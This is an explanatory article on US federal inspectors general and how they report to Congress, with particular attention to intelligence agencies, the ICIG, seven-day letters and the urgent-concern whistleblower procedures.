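# Inspectors general as informants to Congress inside classified agencies

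## What is an inspector general, and who does one report to?

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports to both its head and Congress. The US federal government has more than 70 IGs. Most work under the Inspector General Act of 1978, which requires each IG to keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about serious problems. This is called dual reporting. In agencies that work in secret, the IG can be one of the few insiders with a legal duty to tell legislators what is going wrong.

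### What the office can and cannot do

Most of an inspector general's (IG's) work is auditing and investigating. Audits examine how a program spends its money and whether its controls work, and investigations look into suspected wrongdoing. *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey 2021), a Congressional Research Service study, describes the powers IGs have for this work. They have a right of timely access to their agency's records and direct access to its head. They can administer oaths and issue subpoenas that courts will enforce. Some of their staff can make arrests and execute warrants under the Attorney General's supervision.

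IGs have limited subpoena power. Before the 1978 law passed, the Justice Department's Criminal Division worried that IGs might use subpoenas to compel testimony, which was traditionally a job for grand juries. John Keeney, the division's acting head, told a hearing of the U.S. Senate (1978) that the division now understood the power to cover only records and documents. IGs also cannot subpoena federal agencies, including their own. They rely instead on their right of access to agency records. Under the 1978 Act, an IG who was unreasonably refused records had to report this to the agency head, which helped little if the head was the one refusing.

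Garvey explained that IGs may recommend corrective action but cannot compel or prohibit anything the agency does, and that they may not run any of its programs. An IG who ran a program would end up auditing their own work.

A provision printed in the U.S. Code gives the agency head six months to decide what to do about an audit recommendation and twelve months from the report to finish doing it. If the head misses the second deadline, the IG must list the matter in every regular report to Congress until the work is complete. But the head may decide that no action is necessary, which closes the matter. *White House Inspection* (2026), a law review article, counts the lack of enforcement power among the main weaknesses of IGs as investigators of the executive branch, along with their limited jurisdiction and their exposure to removal. This criticism is partly fair, but the 1978 design relied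 on IGs to report problems to the agency head and a legislator with a vote on the agency's budget, who could fix them, rather than to fix the problems themselves.

### The scandals behind the 1978 Act

The history in a staff review by GAO (1980), Congress's audit office, begins with Billy Sol Estes, a Texas businessman who stored grain under an Agriculture Department program. For almost a decade, several units of the department and other agencies looked into his affairs without sharing what they found. His financial statements showed his net worth rising from $6 million to $13 million in about six months. A suspicious Agriculture official in Dallas sent them to the tax authorities, whose files showed that Estes owed no tax because of multi-million-dollar losses, but nobody there told Agriculture. The government acted only in early 1962, when the editor of a weekly paper in Pecos, Texas, suggested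 that Estes had borrowed millions against fertilizer tanks that did not exist.

The Secretary of Agriculture responded by putting the department's auditors and investigators under a single "Inspector General". A later secretary abolished the post in 1974. That a secretary could abolish an office created by a predecessor became one of the arguments for establishing inspectors general by law.

In 1974 and 1975, a House subcommittee under L. H. Fountain of North Carolina examined the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which spent about $118 billion a year and employed more than 129,000 people. The department's central investigative unit had ten investigators and a ten-year backlog. In 1976, Congress gave HEW the first inspector general established by statute. Fountain's subcommittee then held hearings on other agencies and found similar problems. *Statutory Offices of Inspector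 General (Leadership and Resources)*, a 1981 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, summarized the findings. Some investigators answered to the officials whose programs they were examining, and superiors had ordered some to drop inquiries already under way. Some agencies took up to 20 years to audit all their activities, and no procedure ensured that Congress heard about serious problems.

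Watergate was also part of the bill's background. Stuart Eizenstat, formerly President Carter's chief domestic policy adviser, recalled the misuse of the IRS and the CIA against domestic enemies, according to Federal News Network's *Inspectors general, a good-government 'experiment,' celebrate 40 years of oversight*. Every agency the bill covered opposed it, as did the Justice Department and the White House budget office, but the House passed it by 388 to 6. Carter, who had come to support it, signed it in October 1978.

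*Public Law 95-452* (1978) put an inspector general (IG) in each of twelve agencies. The president appoints these IGs, subject to Senate confirmation, "without regard to political affiliation" and on the basis of integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigations. Each IG is "under the general supervision" of the agency head, or of the next in rank if the head delegates the task. Nobody else in the agency may supervise the IG. But neither official may "prevent or prohibit" the IG from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena.

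An agency head supervises the IG but generally cannot stop an IG's inquiry. Courts have at times called this supervision "nominal", Garvey noted, although the Supreme Court still treats the head as one of the IG's supervisors. In practice, a head can still influence an IG's work through softer means, such as money and delay. Congress evidently knew this, because it now requires an IG's regular reports to describe any attempt by the agency to interfere, including through budget constraints or by withholding information. The bar on stopping an inquiry also has exceptions, which matter most in national security agencies.

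### One report's journey

IGs ordinarily inform Congress through a report that each of them writes twice a year. At the Department of Health and Human Services, HEW's successor, for example, the Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* follows the timetable that Congress set in 1978 and that is still in the U.S. Code.

1. The IG's staff gather the work of the six months that end on March 31. The report describes significant problems and abuses, the IG's recommendations, and earlier recommendations that the department has not yet carried out.
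2. By April 30 the IG gives the report to the secretary.
3. The secretary has 30 days to send it to the appropriate committees of Congress, along with a separate report containing the secretary's own comments and figures on how the department has handled audit findings.
4. Within 60 days of that, the department must make copies available to the public.

A second report, on the six months to September 30, is due by October 31.

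An agency head can add comments to an IG's report but cannot change its contents or keep it from Congress, as GAO explained in 1980. The reporting section of the Act does not expressly forbid editing, but the rule follows from its instruction that the head "shall" transmit the IG's report, with any comments in a separate document. A committee therefore receives two accounts of the same problem and can call in both people to explain the difference.

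IGs can also inform Congress between their April and October reports. The Act requires them to keep Congress informed through these reports "and otherwise", which allows letters, briefings and testimony. In 1998 June Gibbs Brown, then the HHS inspector general, told a Senate committee that information had to go directly from IGs to Congress without prior clearance by the agency or the administration. For particularly serious or flagrant problems, IGs can also use the seven-day letter, a faster written route that, like the semiannual reports, passes through the agency head.

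### Can one officer serve two branches?

The original bill, which Fountain and Jack Brooks introduced in February 1977, would have had IGs send their reports straight to Congress instead of through the agency head. Three weeks later, *Inspector General Legislation* (1977), a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), concluded that the bill was unconstitutional. The executive branch treats OLC's legal opinions as binding on itself.

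OLC based its argument on Article II of the Constitution, which vests the executive power in the president. It took that power to include controlling everyone who carries out the laws, and coordinating and supervising what the executive branch tells Congress. Under the bill, an IG would report to an agency head and so belong to the executive branch, but would have to send Congress reports that no superior had cleared. The IG would also have to give Congress any document it requested, even one the president wanted to withhold under executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some information from the other branches. OLC called these "divided and possibly inconsistent obligations" and the resulting officer "neither fish nor fowl". It also objected to making the president explain the removal of an IG, arguing that the power to remove a subordinate inside an executive department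 belongs to the president alone.

In John Harmon's memorandum, OLC regarded a duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" as improper in itself, because it believed a legislature should not continuously supervise agencies. Harmon acknowledged a weakness in this position, since Congress had already enacted numerous laws with similar requirements, and many were in force.

Congress replied partly on practical grounds. In its report on the bill, which GAO quoted, the Senate committee called it "a fact of life" that managers do not always come forward with evidence of failings in their own programs. The evidence might embarrass the agency head or cause a favored program to lose support in Congress. Someone with no stake in the program had to look for failings and be able to report them over the manager's head. John Wydler, a member of Fountain's subcommittee, said that everybody has a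 theoretical right to criticize the boss, and he wanted an official who could do so without getting fired.

The rest of the reply was in how the Act was drafted. Comparing the bill, OLC's demands and the final Act shows how far each side moved.

| | Bill of February 1977 | What OLC wanted | Act of October 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends reports to Congress | The IG | The agency head | The agency head |
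| Control over their contents | None | The agency head supervises them | The agency head may add comments |
| Flagrant abuses | Congress hears within 7 days of discovery | An exception for executive privilege, or no such rule | The IG tells the head at once; the head tells Congress within 7 days |
| Documents that Congress requests | The IG must supply them | Room for a claim of privilege | No such duty in the sections on duties, reports and powers |
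| Removal of an IG | The president tells both houses why | No duty to explain | The president tells both houses why |

An inspector general's reports go to Congress through the agency head, as OLC wanted, but the head must pass them on unaltered and so has little of the supervisory control the route was meant to provide. The constitutional objection persisted, and in 2025 the Trump administration argued that the Act intruded on the president's powers, as Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* reported.

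### Removal, with reasons and then with notice

Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the president may remove an IG but must communicate the reasons to both houses of Congress. The original text set no deadline for doing so and no standard for what counted as a reason.

Ronald Reagan removed every sitting inspector general (IG) on his first day in office, January 20, 1981. The House Committee on Government Operations found that his letters to Congress gave no specific reasons and strongly suggested that he was replacing the IGs routinely, as political appointees expect. Nobody had seriously reviewed their performance beforehand. Four months later, all sixteen posts were vacant. Reagan assured members of Congress that he did not want to politicize the offices, and six of the former IGs later got posts again. The committee concluded that the mass removal went against the intent of the law,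 but it had no remedy to offer.

Congress returned to the problem in 2007 and 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General* compares two bills that would have given IGs fixed terms, allowed their removal only for cause, and required 15 or 30 days' notice to Congress. Only the notice requirement became part of the general law. Since the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008, the president has had to give both houses written reasons at least 30 days before removing or transferring an IG, a rule now in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*.

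The president can remove an IG 30 days after notifying Congress, even if Congress objects. During those 30 days the IG is still in office with access to the files, so members can ask what the IG is working on and press the president to reconsider. In 2022 Congress tightened the wording about the reasons a president must give, but kept the basic arrangement.

Whether Congress could go further and forbid dismissal without cause depends partly on what kind of officer an IG is. Constitutional law distinguishes principal officers, who answer directly to the president and need Senate confirmation, from inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's supervision. Congress may let the president, a department head or a court appoint inferior officers without the Senate, though it can also require confirmation. An IG under a department head's "general supervision" looks like an inferior officer,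 even if the Senate confirms the IG. The distinction has become more important since June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down removal protections for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) pointed out that the Court did not explicitly address inferior officers.

### Why secrecy raises the stakes

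In an open agency, the IG is one of many people keeping watch. The Estes affair became public because a small-town editor could write about missing fertilizer tanks, which no editor could do for a surveillance program whose existence is classified. Freedom of information law exempts properly classified records, and an employee who goes to a newspaper risks prison. People rarely sue over secret programs because they don't know about them, and when they do sue, the government can ask the judge to keep secrets out of the case. That leaves Congress, which mostly knows only what the agencies choose to tell it.

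The U.S. Code section on IG reports does not authorize the public release of information that an executive order protects for national security. It also says that, apart from an exception for tax records, nothing in the IG statute permits anyone to withhold information from Congress. The public therefore may not see parts of a semiannual report that covers secret work, but the duty to inform Congress still applies.

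The 1978 Act did little for secret agencies. It created no IG at the Defense, Justice, State or Treasury departments. The defense secretary was required to report to Congress on the work of the department's existing auditors and investigators, but could leave out anything that might threaten national security or disclose an intelligence activity. The chairs and senior minority members of the relevant committees would then receive only a general description of what was left out. The intelligence agencies got statutory IGs later, including, in 2010, an Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) responsible for all of them.

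The Senate and the House each have a select committee on intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies on behalf of the other members. A smaller group, the Gang of Eight, consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the chair and ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party) of each intelligence committee. When the president decides that extraordinary circumstances require it, the law allows the executive branch to tell only these eight about a covert action. The other members of the intelligence committees, who would normally question an IG about such a program, may then not know that it exists.

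## How are the intelligence agencies' inspectors general set up?

### Why the CIA came late

The CIA has had an inspector general since January 1952, more than 25 years before the Inspector General Act, according to the CIA's history of the office. But the IG reported only to the agency's director, who appointed the IG and could dismiss them at any time.

Congress was dealing with the CIA separately when it passed the 1978 Act. In 1976 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into abuses by the intelligence agencies, found that the CIA's IG had trouble getting information, had too few good staff and had no authority to help congressional overseers. But it did not recommend an independent IG. David Boren, who later chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said the Church Committee had feared that presidential appointment would politicize the post. He was speaking at a hearing published as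 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *S. 1818-To Establish an Independent Inspector General* (1988). The CIA also told Congress in 1976 that it had corrected the shortcomings. Worries about secrecy probably mattered too, since they came up again each time Congress considered an IG for a department that handled secrets.

The Iran-Contra affair reopened the question. In the mid-1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and supported rebels in Nicaragua despite a congressional ban on that support. The committees that investigated the affair reported in November 1987 that the CIA's IG office appeared to have lacked the "manpower, resources, or tenacity" to find key facts that other investigators had found. They blamed this partly on the fact that the IG, the deputy and the inspectors often went on to jobs in the units they had inspected, which gave them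 a reason to go easy on those units.

*One Lantern in the Darkest Night* (Ryan Check and Radsan, 2010) retells a story from the memoir of CIA officer Floyd Paseman, who suspected his station chief of taking government furniture and told the visiting IG in confidence. The chief soon retaliated, and Paseman learned that the chief and the IG were old friends.

### The 1989 law

Senator Arlen Specter introduced a bill to give the CIA a Senate-confirmed IG. William Webster, the CIA director, opposed it. In January 1988 he wrote to the Senate intelligence committee that he had overhauled the office, and that the IG would now report directly to him and hold the rank of a deputy director. Specter pointed out that the CIA had promised much the same in 1976. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, testified that he knew of no agency where a statutory IG had weakened security.

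Specter nevertheless agreed to hold back the bill if Webster sent Congress semiannual reports on the IG's work. The Justice Department raised its old constitutional objection even to a milder provision in that year's intelligence authorization bill. According to a CIA (1988) memo, the department considered parts of the provision unconstitutional because they required reports to Congress on the executive branch's deliberations. CIA officials had tried to talk the administration out of seeking a veto.

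The compromise soon broke down. Members of Congress called Webster's first report inadequate and complained that the second left out some of the IG's reports. When the House intelligence committee asked to see selected reports, Webster first refused, then let a subcommittee chair and some staff read them without taking notes. In July 1989 he argued that CIA employees would be less open with an IG whose reports went to Congress. His worry was reasonable, but it applies to every IG who reports to both an agency head and Congress, and Congress had accepted that drawback elsewhere. Specter revived his bill within days. In November the Senate voted 64 to 34 to set aside a motion to strike the IG provisions, as Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 289* (1989) records, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill into law on November 30.

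Under the 1989 law, the president appoints the CIA's IG with the Senate's consent. Only the president can remove the IG, and he or she must give the intelligence committees the reasons for doing so. The law also gave the office its own budget account and a career staff. The IG's semiannual reports go to the committees through the director.

Kaiser (1989), in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*, judged the new CIA IG stronger than the old one but weaker than those under the 1978 Act. The new IG had no subpoena power and could report suspected crimes to the attorney general only through the director. Congress later fixed both weaknesses, as the current U.S. Code shows. The CIA's IG still has to inform Congress only in the ways the CIA statute sets out, whereas the 1978 Act requires IGs to inform Congress through specified reports "and otherwise".

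But the 1989 law also required the CIA's IG, unlike other IGs, to report some matters directly to the intelligence committees. At first, these were unresolved disputes with the director, inquiries focused on the director, and failures to obtain important documents.

Two decades later, Check and Radsan called the results "mixed". They found that the statutory IG had not exposed major failings that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but had in some cases shown an independence that might not have been possible before.

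### The 2010 law that created the ICIG

The CIA's IG could examine only the CIA, and other agencies' IGs had the same limit. The IG in the DNI's office could examine only that office. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) explains that no single IG had authority over problems that crossed agency lines or over the DNI's programs across the intelligence community. If two agencies ran a program together, each IG could examine only their own agency's part, unless the offices agreed to work jointly.

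In October 2010 Congress replaced the Director of National Intelligence's in-house inspector general with the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG). Section 3033 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code governs the office.

Subsection (c) covers appointment and removal. The president nominates the ICIG and the Senate confirms the nominee, who needs experience in intelligence or national security in addition to the usual qualifications. The ICIG works under the DNI's general supervision, but only the president can remove the ICIG. The president must first give the two intelligence committees at least 30 days' written notice with detailed reasons. Because the notice doesn't go to both houses, most members of Congress may never learn the reasons. President Trump used this power to remove an ICIG in 2020.

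The ICIG's jurisdiction covers "programs and activities within the responsibility and authority" of the DNI. Within that jurisdiction, subsection (g) gives the ICIG access to relevant records and to any employee or contractor of any intelligence agency. An agency may not refuse access merely because the material is compartmented. Under subsection (j), the ICIG can also inspect another agency after giving the agency's head reasonable notice and coordinating with the agency's own IG. The other IGs kept all their existing duties.

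Subsection (g) also gives the ICIG the usual IG power to subpoena records. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the Defense Department's IG can also compel people who are not federal employees to testify. The ICIG issued no subpoenas in the six months to March 2026.

The DNI has some control over the ICIG's budget, because the ICIG submits its request to the DNI, who may ask Congress for less. But subsection (n) requires the DNI to show the intelligence and appropriations committees both figures, along with any comments from the ICIG, so the members who vote on the budget can see any cut.

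Subsection (k) covers reporting. Semiannual reports, seven-day letters and employees' urgent concerns all go to the intelligence committees through the DNI, who may add comments. In five situations, however, the ICIG must notify the committees immediately and directly:

1. The ICIG and the DNI cannot resolve a disagreement that affects the ICIG's work.
2. An inquiry focuses on a current or former senior official, such as the head of an intelligence agency or someone whom the president or the DNI appointed.
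3. The ICIG has to report a possible crime by such an official to the Justice Department.
4. The Justice Department tells the ICIG whether it will prosecute such an official.
5. The ICIG has tried every alternative and still cannot obtain significant documents.

The CIA's IG now has a similar list that covers a narrower set of officials. This direct route is close to what the 1977 House bill proposed for all IG reports, but it covers only cases in which the agency head would have an obvious reason to delay or soften the news. An ICIG who finds a serious failing outside the five cases must still report it through the DNI.

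### Who can stop an inquiry?

The law usually bars agency heads from stopping an inspector general's inquiry, but the director of national intelligence, the CIA director and the defense secretary can each do so on national security grounds. Congress must be notified each time one of them uses this power. The three laws that grant it differ in their wording.

| | DNI | CIA director | Defense secretary |
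|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries the official can stop | Any | Any | Those that need access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security |
| Test | Necessary to protect "vital national security interests" | Necessary to protect "vital national security interests" | Necessary to preserve "the national security interests" |
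| Other steps the official can expressly block | None | Subpoenas | Subpoenas and access to the information |
| Notice to Congress | The DNI gives reasons within 7 days | The director gives reasons within 7 days | The IG reports within 30 days, and the secretary gives reasons within a further 30 |
| Who receives it | Intelligence committees | Intelligence committees | Armed services and government oversight committees, and other appropriate committees |

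Kaiser thought the word "vital" presumably set a higher bar for the CIA director than for the defense secretary. It is hard to know how much the difference matters, since the official who wants to stop the inquiry also decides whether it meets the test. None of the three laws lets a committee reverse the decision. A committee that objects has to rely on its ordinary powers, such as hearings and the budget.

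The defense secretary's power covers fewer subjects but gives more control over them. In the listed areas, the Pentagon's IG works under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control", so the secretary can steer an inquiry as well as stop it. Intelligence is one of those areas, so the IG has the least independence in the work that is hardest for outsiders to see.

When an official stops an inquiry at the Pentagon, the IG is the first to tell Congress. At the CIA and the DNI's office, the official who stopped the inquiry writes to Congress first, and may withhold a copy of the letter from the IG if it would reveal intelligence sources or methods. The IG can then send comments to the congressional committees. If a director stopped an inquiry without telling anyone, the IG could probably still reach the committees by reporting an unresolved disagreement.

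The U.S. Code gives the treasury secretary, the attorney general and the homeland security secretary a similar power to stop inquiries. At the Energy Department, which builds nuclear weapons, the secretary can bar the IG from seeing certain nuclear and intelligence information, under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*. The secretary must give the IG written reasons within seven days, and the IG then has 30 days to inform Congress. The IG could formally continue an inquiry after being denied the information, but might make no progress without it.

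There is little public evidence about how often officials use these powers. The Pentagon's IG told GAO in 1988 that no defense secretary had used them in the roughly six years since the office was created. Later use is harder to trace, particularly at the CIA and the DNI's office, where the statement of reasons may be classified. The powers can also have an effect without being used, if an IG avoids a subject because the agency head would probably object.

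### Twelve offices for eighteen agencies

The US intelligence community has 18 members, legally called "elements". Some are whole agencies, such as the CIA, and others are small offices inside departments. Twelve inspectors general oversee them.

| Inspector general | Intelligence elements covered |
|---|---|
| ICIG | The DNI's office, and the DNI's programs across all 18 elements |
| CIA | The CIA |
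| National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, which intercepts communications |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | That agency |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | That agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps |
| National Reconnaissance Office | That office, which runs spy satellites |
| Defense Department | The intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, and the four defense agencies above |
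| Justice Department | The intelligence arms of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration |
| Department of Homeland Security | The department's intelligence office and Coast Guard intelligence |
| Energy Department | The department's intelligence office |
| State Department | The department's intelligence bureau |
| Treasury Department | The department's intelligence office |

These IGs differ in who appoints them. The heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency appoint their own IGs, as the NSA's director once did. Snider and Battaglia (2013) argued in *NSA needs independent inspector general* that an independent IG would make violations at the NSA more likely to be found and reported, and would increase public support for the agency's work. Britt Snider had been the CIA's IG. In 2014 Congress made the NSA's IG a presidential appointee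 subject to Senate confirmation.

The offices' jurisdictions overlap. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its own IG, the Pentagon's IG and the ICIG may all have a claim to examine the same surveillance program. Under the 2010 law, IGs in this position must quickly decide among themselves who will do the work. If they cannot agree, they can ask for help from the Intelligence Community Inspectors General Forum, a group of all twelve IGs that the ICIG chairs. If that fails too, the question goes to the DNI and the head of the department concerned, so the officials whose programs are under examination can end up choosing who examines them.

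The forum can discuss disputes and share information, but the law gives it "no administrative authority over any inspector general".

### What the ICIG asked for in 2026

In the semiannual report for the period to March 2026, the ICIG, Christopher Fox, told Congress that this arrangement had often been insufficient. He blamed thin staffing, patchy information-sharing and the lack of binding authority. He added that referring a dispute to the DNI and a department head was not a practical way to make an office comply on time.

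For example, a 2019 law required a system for telling the ICIG when whistleblowers complained to other IGs about matters within the DNI's jurisdiction. The ICIG's office didn't issue its first guidance until July 2023. By 2026 the system consisted of reports that staff compiled by hand from the few IG offices taking part. The ICIG could therefore miss several complaints in different agencies that pointed to the same problem.

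Fox asked Congress for the power to issue binding procedures where jurisdictions overlap. Other IGs would have to give timely notice of inquiries that might affect another office and share finished work by a deadline, and the ICIG would choose which office leads. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community argued that these changes would leave each IG's independence intact. That is plausible for notices and deadlines, but letting the ICIG choose the lead office is riskier. Twelve separate IGs coordinate badly but are harder to silence than one, and an ICIG who was too close to the president could weaken that protection by assigning a sensitive inquiry to a friendly office.

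The second request concerned the powers of criminal investigators. The ICIG's staff can investigate misconduct, but unlike investigators for many other IGs, they have no explicit authority to make arrests, execute warrants or carry firearms, so the office has to work through the Justice Department and other agencies. In the same six months, it helped them obtain eight grand jury subpoenas. According to the report, the office's mandate covers about 120,000 people and roughly $100 billion in programs.

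In July 2026 the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would grant these powers, as Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reported. In a statement supporting the bill, Fox wrote that an ICIG with law enforcement authority could have been the "missing institutional safeguard" in earlier eras of intelligence abuse. The history of the CIA's IG only partly supports this. Investigators who could execute warrants might have preserved evidence sooner, but arrest powers would not have fixed the problems with staffing, tenacity and career ties that the Iran-Contra committees had complained about.

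The office's recent caseload is also modest. It completed 11 investigations in the six months to March 2026 and substantiated the allegations in two. One of the two concerned a former contractor who had helped others obtain fraudulent project-management certificates.

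## How does an urgent matter reach Congress?

A problem that an IG finds in October may not reach Congress in a semiannual report until the following May. The law provides two faster routes for serious matters. An IG can report a problem on their own judgment in a seven-day letter. An employee or contractor who wants to tell Congress about wrongdoing can file an urgent-concern complaint with an IG, who first judges whether it looks credible. People easily confuse the two routes because the agency head has seven days to send the document to Congress in both cases.

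### The seven-day letter

An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, abuses or deficiencies in an agency's programs must report them to the agency head immediately. The head then has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress and, as with a semiannual report, may not alter it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), 68 of the 70 statutory IGs have this duty. The exceptions are the IGs of the Capitol Police and GAO, who may write such reports anyway.

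If part of a letter from the ICIG concerns a department, the U.S. Code requires the DNI to send that part to the committees that oversee the department as well as to the intelligence committees. For example, a letter about the FBI's intelligence arm would also go to the committees that oversee the Justice Department.

The seven days start when the agency head receives the report, so they don't limit how long the IG takes to send it. The law does not define "particularly serious or flagrant", and an IG may spend months investigating before deciding that a problem qualifies.

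IGs seem to write these letters rarely, though nobody publishes a complete count. In August 2012 Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, asked about their use since January 2009. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2012) replied that it had sent none. One letter that became public came from the acting IG of the Environmental Protection Agency in October 2019, after the administrator's chief of staff refused to cooperate fully with an audit and an investigation.

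The threat of a letter can persuade an agency head to fix a flagrant problem or hand over missing records, because a letter would put the problem before legislators within a week, in the IG's own words. But the Act requires IGs to report flagrant problems and does not provide for bargaining over them. If an IG settles for a quiet fix, Congress may never learn that the problem existed. A low number of letters could therefore mean that agencies have few flagrant problems, that IGs get results without writing, or that IGs avoid confronting the official who supervises them.

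### What counts as an urgent concern

The other route dates from the *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998*. The main whistleblower law for federal employees, passed in 1989, excludes the intelligence agencies, as DeVine explained in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024), a legislative history. The 1998 Act gave those agencies' employees and contractors their own procedure for reporting "urgent concerns".

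The section of the U.S. Code that governs the ICIG now defines an urgent concern as any of the following:

1. A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy.
2. A false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding from Congress, on an important fact about the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity.
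3. A reprisal, or a threat of one, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

An analyst who thinks a drone campaign is unwise has a policy disagreement, which the definition excludes. If the same analyst finds that officials gave Congress false casualty figures, that is an urgent concern.

Only employees of the 18 intelligence elements, people on assignment to one, and employees of contractors to the intelligence community can complain. Former employees qualify if the complaint relates to their time in the job. Any of these people can go to the ICIG. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* and the separate CIA statute let many of them go instead to the IG for their own agency or department. FBI staff can complain to the Justice Department's IG, and CIA staff to the CIA's. Staff of the NSA and the three other defense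 intelligence agencies can complain to the Pentagon's IG. Their own agencies' IGs can accept complaints on the Pentagon IG's behalf, but must pass them on within seven days.

### An invented complaint

Suppose Dana works for an NSA contractor. She discovers that the agency told the Senate intelligence committee it had deleted a database of Americans' phone records, when it had in fact kept a copy. She decides to report this to the ICIG.

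1. On Monday, March 1, 2027, Dana sends the ICIG a written complaint. She may tell a member or staffer of an intelligence committee that she has complained and on what date, but this provision does not let her describe the complaint.
2. On March 4 she confirms to the ICIG that she intends to report the matter to Congress. This starts a period of 14 calendar days, so the ICIG has until March 17 to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
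3. On March 15 the ICIG decides that it does, and sends it to the DNI with a notice of the decision. The ICIG must tell Dana within three days.
4. The DNI has until March 22 to forward the complaint to both intelligence committees, with any comments.

Congress would have the complaint three weeks after Dana filed it. The ICIG would only have to decide whether it "appears credible", not prove it.

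If the ICIG had instead found on March 15 that the complaint did not appear credible, Dana could still have gone to the committees. She would first have had to give the DNI, through the ICIG, a statement of her complaint and notice that she planned to contact the committees, then obtain and follow the DNI's directions for doing so securely. The law sets no deadline for these directions, and courts cannot review what the DNI or the ICIG does under the procedure, so a DNI who never replied could leave Dana waiting indefinitely.

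This is most dangerous when the complaint is about the DNI, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation argued after a 2025 complaint against Tulsi Gabbard. Other agency heads can declare a conflict of interest and return a complaint to their IG, who then sends it to the DNI and, for Pentagon agencies, to the defense secretary. This works only if the head admits the conflict, and the ICIG's statute has no equivalent procedure for the DNI. The ICIG can still report directly to the committees on an inquiry into a senior official, but must open the inquiry first.

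### The constitutional dispute of 1998

The procedure runs through the agency head because of a dispute over who controls secrets. A Senate bill, S. 1668, would have given employees a much more direct route to Congress. It would have required the president to tell them that they could lawfully give Congress classified information if they reasonably believed it was direct and specific evidence of misconduct. Misconduct included gross mismanagement and waste as well as crimes.

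*Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998), the Department of Justice's testimony to the House intelligence committee, sets out the executive branch's objection to the Senate bill. The department argued that the president's powers to command the armed forces and conduct foreign relations include deciding how, when and under what circumstances Congress receives certain secrets. The two branches normally negotiate over sensitive information, but the bill would have let any employee with a clearance bypass that negotiation on their own judgment, whatever the effect on the president's work.

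The department relied heavily on history. In 1792 the House asked George Washington for papers about a failed military expedition. His cabinet, which included Thomas Jefferson and Alexander Hamilton, advised him to refuse any papers whose disclosure would injure the public. Washington produced the papers after the House narrowed its request to those "of a public nature". Two years later he withheld parts of some diplomatic correspondence from the Senate. The department also cited *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court traced the president's authority over national security information mainly to his role as commander in chief.

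These precedents support some presidential control over secrets, but they apply poorly to whistleblowers. Washington was answering requests from a Congress that already knew what to ask about. A committee cannot request papers about wrongdoing it has never heard of, and the officials who would decide whether to release them may be the wrongdoers. *Egan* was about whether a federal board could review the loss of a security clearance, not about Congress's access to information. The department made a better and more practical argument that a single employee may not know what harm a disclosure would do.

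A rival House bill, H.R. 3829, dealt with that problem by sending complaints through an IG and the agency head. The department accepted the bill as constitutional because of a clause covering "the exceptional case". It would have let the agency head or the Director of Central Intelligence, who then led the intelligence agencies, withhold a complaint to protect vital law enforcement, foreign affairs or national security interests. That official could also have barred the employee from going to the committees, but would have had to promptly tell the committees why.

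Congress enacted the House bill's procedure without that clause. Under the 1998 Act, an agency head can comment on a credible complaint but has no stated power to withhold it. In its findings, Congress declared that it had a "need to know" of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch, the phrase officials use when deciding who may see a secret. It also found no legal basis for requiring employees to get permission before giving the intelligence committees classified information about wrongdoing. It called the new procedure "additional", which implies that employees were already free to go to the committees.

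The findings state only Congress's view, however, so an employee who relied on them alone would be taking a risk. The Department of Justice later raised the same objection to a similar bill, S. 274. The 1998 Act avoided the disagreement by giving the executive a role in security and timing, but it left open what would happen if a president ordered an agency head not to forward a complaint. That question arose in 2019 over a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president.

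### What Congress has changed since

The 2010 law that created the ICIG let employees and contractors across the intelligence community report urgent concerns to that office. In 2014 Congress allowed complainants to tell the intelligence committees that they had filed a complaint, and when, so the committees could ask what happened to it.

In March 2022, Congress gave the IG who receives a complaint "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether it is an urgent concern. DeVine traced this change to the 2019 dispute, in which OLC had disagreed with the ICIG on that question. In December 2022, Congress broadened the definition so that an urgent concern no longer had to involve classified information or, for complaints to the ICIG, fall within the DNI's authority. It still has to relate to an intelligence activity, unless it is a complaint of reprisal. The printed U.S. Code section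 for the other IGs still has the older definition, with the 2022 changes in its notes, because Congress reorganized that part of the code in December 2022 using a text from 2021.

A December 2024 law extended the process to former employees and required IGs to help people put a complaint in writing, or to write down a spoken one. It also protected people who give an IG classified information they had no clearance to see, if they follow security procedures.

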